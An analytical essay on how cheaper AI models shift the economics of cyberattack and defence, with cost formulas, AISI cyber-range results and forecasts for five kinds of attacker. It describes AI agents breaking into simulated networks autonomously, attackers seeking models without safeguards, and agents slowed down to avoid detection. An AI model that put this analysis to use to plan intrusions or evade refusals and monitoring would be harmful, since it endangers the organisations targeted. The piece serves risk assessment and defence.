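Organisations were struggling to fix security flaws fast enough even before the latest models. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes an analysis by Qualys, a security company, of more than a billion records it supplied to Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The records cover four years of efforts to fix flaws that attackers were known to use, and they show defenders working harder but still falling behind. According to The Record, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave"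 as AI uncovers flaws that have built up over decades. The wave may pass once developers have cleared that backlog.

### The whole sum or a tenth of it

Outsiders also search for flaws, and many developers pay them a bounty for an honest report. In cryptocurrency, the bounty is typically about a tenth of the money at risk, while a thief can take all of it. Suppose that a scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw, and a thief and an honest finder with the same tool each get there first half the time. If V is the amount a thief could steal, the average profit per scan is

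thief: V / 2,000 − $3

honest finder: 0.1 × V / 2,000 − $3

The thief breaks even at $6,000 and the honest finder at $60,000, so between those amounts scanning is profitable only for thieves. If scans become ten times cheaper, the break-even points fall to $600 and $6,000. Honest finders can then profitably scan the contracts that only thieves could before, but smaller contracts, between $600 and $6,000, become profitable for thieves alone. The tenfold gap remains until bounties rise. zkSecurity, a company that audits cryptocurrency software, reports a rapid increase in exploits of smaller projects and no fall in total losses. This fits the pattern but does not prove that it is the cause.

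The calculation leaves out the thief's risk of prison and the cost of laundering the money. It also leaves out the contract's owner, who stands to lose the whole sum and can scan the code before anyone else sees it. At the same odds, a $3 scan is worthwhile for an owner whose contract will hold more than $3,000, provided that a thief would otherwise find the flaw. Owners therefore have good reason to search even without a bounty, but they need to know that such tools exist and be able to fix the flaws they find.

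### Which defenders gain

Large software makers gain most. They have the source code, automated tests, the authority to release fixes and staff who understand the program. Some also got access to restricted models before the public did. Mozilla connected Claude Mythos Preview to the systems it had already built for testing its browser and tracking flaws. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox, counting flaws from all sources. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its main systems. A company that runs its own service can also install fixes without waiting for customers.

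Small firms rarely write the software they depend on, so they benefit when their suppliers search it for flaws and install the fixes automatically. If firms have to install the fixes themselves, the extra fixes mean more work. Small firms are also losing some free protection as AI agents make expert hacking skills less scarce. Irregular gives the example of a 50-person software company that seldom faced expert intruders because such people had more valuable targets.

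Cheaper tokens could also give small firms a better defence. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 45 cents per question in the Splunk test. At that price per alert, an agent that investigates 100 security alerts a day would cost about $16,000 a year. After a tenfold price fall it would cost $1,600, far less than an analyst. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists detection and automated response among the main uses of AI for defenders. In the simulated military network, the AI defender kept the attacking agent from taking over any machines. But a firm would still need useful logs and either a person who can act on a warning or enough trust in the agent to let it shut down machines.

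Falling prices help defenders of old equipment least. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave* (2026) warns that attackers expect some systems to be too hard to update quickly. When a manufacturer has stopped issuing fixes for a machine, cheaper searches can reveal more of its flaws but don't give the owner a way to repair them. The owner can isolate the machine from the network or replace it, and neither gets much cheaper when token prices fall.

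## Which attackers gain most, and how soon

When computing gets cheaper, more attackers can afford a given attack, and the richest attackers can attempt harder ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. If both effects hold for hacking, small attackers will keep gaining the abilities that large ones had a few years earlier, while the large ones move on to harder targets.

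Pilz and colleagues write about the cost of training models. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy, for example, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They imagine a large company, a smaller firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As training becomes more efficient, the company is the first to build a model with a new capability. The smaller firm follows, and then the individual, but by then the company's models can do much more.

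Unlike these developers, attackers use models that someone else has trained, so a novice can gain a new capability on the day a company publishes a model, without waiting for training to get cheaper. But safeguards can keep a capability from an attacker who could easily pay for it. For attackers, the access effect therefore depends on availability as well as price.

### What a thousand times the budget buys

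Under the log-linear formula, S = a + b × log10(N), multiplying the budget by ten adds b steps to an agent's progress, and multiplying it by a thousand adds only 3 × b. The table applies this to Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack, where b is about 5.8 and 100 million tokens cost about $85. AISI tested only up to 100 million tokens, so the figures for larger budgets assume that the formula still holds.

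| Budget | Average steps today | Tokens ten times cheaper | Tokens a hundred times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.50 | 9.8 | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| $85 | 15.6 | 21.4 | 27.2 |
| $8,500 | 27.2 | 32 | 32 |

The small differences between rows can still determine whether an attack is worth anything. Suppose the first data worth stealing is at step 20. At today's prices, only the attacker with $8,500 typically gets that far. If prices fall tenfold, the attacker with $85 does too, and if they fall a hundredfold, so does the one with $8.50.

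The richest attacker's lead over the poorest shrinks from 17 steps to 11, because the richest can't go past step 32, where the attack ends. Pilz and colleagues call such a limit a performance ceiling and expect smaller players to catch up wherever the leaders reach one. GPT-6.2 Astra has already reached the ceiling on Zero Energy. It succeeded in every run, so a larger budget could not have raised its success rate.

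On other targets, models still have much room to improve. The company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". A large budget probably matters most on targets like the hard ones, where the model sometimes succeeds. It matters less on the easiest targets, where everyone will soon succeed, and it may not help on the Elite ones until a better model arrives.

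An attacker with a large budget should concentrate it on one target only if that target is worth far more to them than others. At the success rates in AISI's illustration, an attacker with 2 billion tokens could spend 2 million on each of 1,000 targets and expect 50 successes. Spending them all on one target would give a 59% chance of success, if the trend continued that far. To be the better choice, that target would have to be worth about 85 times as much as an average one. Few criminals have such a target, but an intelligence agency may have several.

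Pilz and colleagues add that a small lead can bring large rewards when two sides compete directly. An attack on an actively defended network is this kind of competition. If both sides use equally good agents, the attacker could succeed by taking a few extra steps before the defender reacts.

### How long until a break-in costs $50

Two attacks from AISI's tests provide starting prices for the waiting-time formula, t = ln(C/B) / ln(r). In April 2026, a successful attack on The Last Ones with Claude Mythos Preview cost an estimated $1,400 in computing. In November, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run through Zero Energy, which is much better protected, cost $168. The table shows how long after each date the same attack would cost $50.

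| Yearly fall (r) | From $1,400 in April 2026 | From $168 in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 3-fold | 3.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1.4 years | 0.5 years |
| 13-fold | 1.3 years | 0.5 years |
| 40-fold | 0.9 years | 0.3 years |

At r = 10, the cost of an attack would fall to $50 in September 2027 based on the April estimate, but in late May 2027 based on the November price, even though the November price is for a harder network.

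The two prices also give a rough estimate of r. A fall from $1,400 to $168 in just over seven months is a pace of about 30-fold a year. The April estimate could be anywhere from $650 to $6,000, so the pace could be between 9-fold and 300-fold. Since the later network was harder, the cost of attacking an equally hard one probably fell further. Costs are also falling between models from the same company. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful attempt on Zero Energy cost $429, 2.6 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's. Prices tend to fall fastest when a capability is very new, as this one is, so 10-fold is still a better guess for the next few years than 30-fold.

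An attacker with $1,000 can already afford the current price and needs only a model without safeguards. For most attackers, that means waiting until someone publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, which would put the release between March and June 2027 if open models keep up with the latest jumps in ability. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC expects comparable open models in 2027.

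Attacking a real network may also cost more. If hiding from a security team took ten times as many tokens as Zero Energy did, the attack would cost $1,680 today, and someone with $50 would have to wait about 18 months to afford it at r = 10. The forecast would be clearly wrong if a success on Zero Energy still cost more than $50 at the end of 2028, because the price would then have fallen less than twofold a year.

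If two attackers can get the same models, the one with a thousand times as much money can afford each new attack three years sooner when the cost of running models falls tenfold a year (r = 10), but less than two years sooner when it falls fortyfold a year (r = 40).

### Forecasts for five kinds of attacker

Solo criminals probably gain most from falling prices because they have some skill, too little time and many possible victims of modest value. The table shows how many median Zero Energy runs each kind of attacker could buy with the maximum budget on RAND's scale, assuming access to GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards.

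| Kind of attacker | Budget per operation | Runs today | Ten times cheaper | A hundred times cheaper | Binding constraint | Confidence in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | $1,000 | 6 | 60 | 600 | A model that won't refuse, then making money | High for break-ins, low for harm |
| Solo criminals | $10,000 | 60 | 600 | 6,000 | Working time | Moderate |
| Organised criminal groups | $1 million | 6,000 | 60,000 | 600,000 | Skilled intruders and negotiators | Moderate |
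| States with small programmes | $1 million to $10 million | 6,000 or more | 60,000 or more | 600,000 or more | Experts and good models | Low |
| Leading cyber powers | $10 million to $1 billion | 60,000 or more | 600,000 or more | 6 million or more | The hardest targets, staying hidden | High for price, moderate for their lead |

Most of these numbers are absurdly large because the cost of computing is no longer the main limit on a single intrusion. It still limits how many targets an attacker can try and how long an agent can work on a hard one.

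#### Novices

Novices can already afford a few serious attempts. Once they can get a capable model that doesn't refuse, a tenfold fall in price will let them make more mistakes, since 60 attempts will cost what six do now. A hundredfold fall adds less, because a beginner who has broken into ten companies and earned nothing will probably earn little from the next hundred. But people who want to show off or cause damage don't need to earn anything, so novices may do more harm through disruption than through theft.

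The experimental evidence is weak. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, novices who completed a hacking challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for people with technical backgrounds. Neither gain was statistically significant. The AI refused requests from half of the participants who used it, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times. The case of the low-skilled hacker whose agent got into at least 14 companies suggests that novices gain much more from agents than from advice, but his logs contained no sign of income. If seized records from 2027 show beginners regularly collecting ransoms, the forecast that they will earn little is wrong.

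#### Solo criminals

The best evidence for this group is the Cairn campaign, in which each break-in cost an estimated $50. Suppose one person has time to make money from 100 break-ins a year, which would cost $5,000 at that price. A tenfold fall in price would save $4,500, and another tenfold fall would save only $450 more.

The larger benefit is being able to choose which break-ins to pursue. After the first tenfold fall in cost, $5,000 buys 1,000 break-ins, and the criminal can pursue the 100 most profitable. After the second, it buys 10,000, though a person or a cheap model has to sort through them. A hundredfold fall therefore helps a solo criminal mainly if agents also take over the work that follows a break-in.

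Confidence in this forecast is only moderate because nobody has published what the Cairn operator earned. If the forecast is right, attacks on small firms should grow faster than attacks on large ones through 2027. Equal growth would suggest that the cost of an attack was not what protected small firms.

#### Organised criminal groups

A thousand Zero Energy runs would cost $168,000 today, less than a fifth of a $1 million ransom. A tenfold price fall would cut that to $16,800, and a hundredfold fall to $1,680. These savings are small compared with the roughly 80% of each ransom that affiliates typically keep for breaking in. Ransomware groups therefore gain more from a model good enough to replace affiliates than from a cheaper one.

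Cheaper AI models make smaller companies worth attacking, but at a hundredth of today's price a ransomware group could break into far more of them than its negotiators could handle. Direct evidence is thin because no leak yet shows how a group divides its work between people and agents. The terms these groups offer affiliates would be a good test. If affiliates still receive about 80% of each ransom at the end of 2027, agents have not replaced them.

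#### States with small programmes

A state with a small programme can already afford thousands of runs, so even a hundredfold price fall changes little. It lacks experts, and an open-weight model that works like an expert could give it abilities it has never had. It may also buy those abilities from a supplier. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged that companies selling intrusion tools would almost certainly build AI into their products.

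This group could therefore gain the most in ability, but this forecast is based almost entirely on reasoning. The state-linked operations of 2026 that investigators have documented in detail mostly point to China. Small programmes may be using agents undetected, or they may lack the staff to choose targets and interpret what they steal. If capable open-weight models are common in 2027 but investigators find no new states breaking into well-protected networks by the end of 2028, lack of access to a model was probably not the main obstacle.

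#### Leading cyber powers

Leading powers gain least from falling prices, because saving $150 per intrusion makes no difference to them. A tenfold drop mainly makes it easier to include low-priority targets, as the espionage group Vapor Panda seems to have done. After a hundredfold drop, the limit would probably be how many people they have to read the stolen material, though models can help with that too.

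The performance effect favours these states. They can spend a thousand times as much on one hard target as a solo criminal can, and test an attack on copies of the target's equipment before using it. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the NCSC considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028, and that China is best placed to use it against critical infrastructure. Old equipment may be the easiest part of that infrastructure to attack. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports another NCSC forecast that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in such equipment at scale by 2028.

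The top agencies' lead depends on hard targets staying hard for everyone else. If a criminal group using public models broke into the kind of network that only those agencies can enter today, the forecast of a lasting lead would be wrong.

### Is money or expertise the tighter limit?

Drawing on AISI's tests of seven models, the NCSC argued in an article that "the limiting factor is increasingly funding, not expertise" (quoted in Verik Editorial's *The Architecture That Was Named*). The NCSC estimated that an attempt at The Last Ones using 100 million tokens costs about £65.

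At £65, though, lack of money holds back hardly anyone who wants to attack one weakly protected network. None of the seven models finished the attack, so that money paid for only part of it. A better model then achieved more than extra spending could. The NCSC's argument is stronger for large campaigns and hard targets, where the bill can reach thousands of dollars.

Researchers could test the claim by giving novices and experts the same agents, without safeguards, and the same budget. If the experts got much further into a realistic network, expertise would still be the tighter limit. The RAND experiment was similar but used older models that mostly gave advice.

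### The NCSC's changing assessments

The NCSC's forecasts have changed quickly. In January 2024, the NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years, but unevenly, and singled out reconnaissance and social engineering. By May 2025, it thought the most important development would be AI's help with finding and exploiting flaws.

According to the 2025 assessment, only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. Most other groups would adapt commercial and open models. Novices, hackers for hire and hacktivists would start with little capability and improve mainly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption, because skilled criminals would sell them AI tools as a service.

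It also considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before the end of 2027 and expected that skilled people would still be needed. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of about 25% to 35%. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs through the Zero Energy range weaken this judgement because the agent worked without human help. They don't refute it, because the range had no security team and the agent started inside the network. In the most advanced real operations of 2026, people still directed the agents.

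The judgement about novices has proved less accurate. Artex, the most widely reported hacking framework, is free, so novices didn't have to wait for skilled criminals to sell them anything. But the prediction that novices would become more capable from a low starting point still fits the known cases.

The forecast about automation would be proved wrong if, before the end of 2027, investigators documented an advanced attack on a defended network in which no person intervened after the start. The new forecasts are just as testable. The NCSC now thinks it highly likely (80% to 90%) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. If no such attack has come to light by the end of that year, the probability will look too high, though a single miss wouldn't disprove it.

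According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. It adds that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks, and that the Zero Energy results don't prove AI can reliably break into well-protected organisations.

### Do skilled attackers gain more?

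Cisco Talos found that sophisticated hackers built much better tools with AI than beginners did, which suggests that AI adds to skill more than it replaces it. RAND's speed measurements are weak evidence for the opposite.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring gains in two different ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises a novice's chance of success against a company from 1% to 10% and an expert's from 40% to 70%. The novice gains more in relative terms, because the novice's chance rises tenfold while the expert's less than doubles. But if each makes 100 attacks, the expert gains 30 successes and the novice nine. If there are a hundred novices for every expert, the novices still add far more successes in total.

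An expert's successful attacks may be worth more than a novice's, because the expert knows which data to take and whom to sell it to. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that the tools these agents use offer no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. If so, agents mainly let experts work faster and at larger scale, while giving novices techniques that used to take years to learn.

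Records from real intrusions could show better than victim counts whether skilled attackers or beginners gain more from AI. If skilled attackers gain more, they should pull further ahead of beginners in how deep they get into networks and how much they earn. If that gap narrows while both groups use similar models, AI is replacing skill.

The NCSC finds today's AI agents noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future tools may hide better. Experts currently have an advantage over novices because they can tell an agent to move slowly, or take over themselves at a sensitive point. If free tools begin to do this automatically, experts will lose part of that advantage.

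### Other costs may set the pace

Some evidence supports a slower timeline, in which cheaper break-ins make little difference until the rest of the criminal business changes. If money laundering is the bottleneck, as Florêncio and Herley argued for bank fraud, criminal income will rise much more slowly than the number of break-ins.

The NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026 are consistent with gradual change. It received 1,831 reports of attacks and rated 80 as nationally significant. For large organisations, 88% of incidents began through familiar routes: an exposed application, phishing, a valid account or a remote service. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

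In early November, experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two findings are compatible because attackers, who seem to have had plenty of easy openings already, mostly used weaknesses that victims had left open for years rather than the newly found flaws.

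Defences will take time to change too. The British government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents, and £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across the economy. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable. In its annual review, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the advantage in the long term, since they control their own systems and can change them. If both are right, the next year or two will be the worst period.

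Under the slow forecast, laundering and negotiation are the bottleneck, so criminal income should barely rise even if break-ins multiply. If break-ins grow tenfold and ransoms and fraud losses grow almost as fast, that forecast was wrong about the bottleneck. Attacks by spies and vandals don't help test this, since neither group needs to be paid.

### Quantitative risk models

Risk models try to turn such arguments into numbers. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that studies AI risk, set out one approach in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It first estimates the risk from several kinds of attack without AI, using the tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. It then estimates how the risk changes with AI, using indicators such as a model's scores on the hacking tests Cybench and BountyBench. Human experts and language models both supply estimates.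 In simplified form, the calculation is

expected harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

AI can raise each factor separately. If it doubles the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes and the share that succeed, expected harm rises eightfold, even if no single attack is worse than before. The factors affected would differ by kind of attacker. Cheap agents might allow more novices to attack, let solo criminals launch more attacks and help states with few experts succeed more often.

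SaferAI links the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of breaking into some company with a capable model and a 5% chance without one, and 70% of novices can get such a model. The overall chance is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 30%. If better safeguards cut the share of novices with access to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 12%. Analysts can use a network to compare the effect of a change in access with that of a change in price or ability, if they can estimate the probabilities.

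*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes the same technique for deciding when a developer should consider a model too dangerous to release without further protection. It notes that people with no expertise in encryption have already used AI to produce and sell ransomware. These cases are evidence about the number of attackers, which developers cannot measure by testing the model alone.

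The inputs are the weak point. If each of three factors could be double or half its estimated value, the result could be eight times too high or too low. The indicators also become outdated quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 94% on Cybench within a small budget, so that test can hardly distinguish a model that fails on Zero Energy from one that succeeds every time. A harder test would have to replace it, and experts would have to estimate again what each score means for real attacks.

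Researchers can check some of these estimates against incident counts. If a model predicted that attacks would only double between spring and autumn 2026, its estimate of attack volume would need to be higher, unless most of the eightfold rise in Japan's breach reports had other causes. The harm per successful attack is harder to check because victims' losses and criminals' earnings are rarely published.
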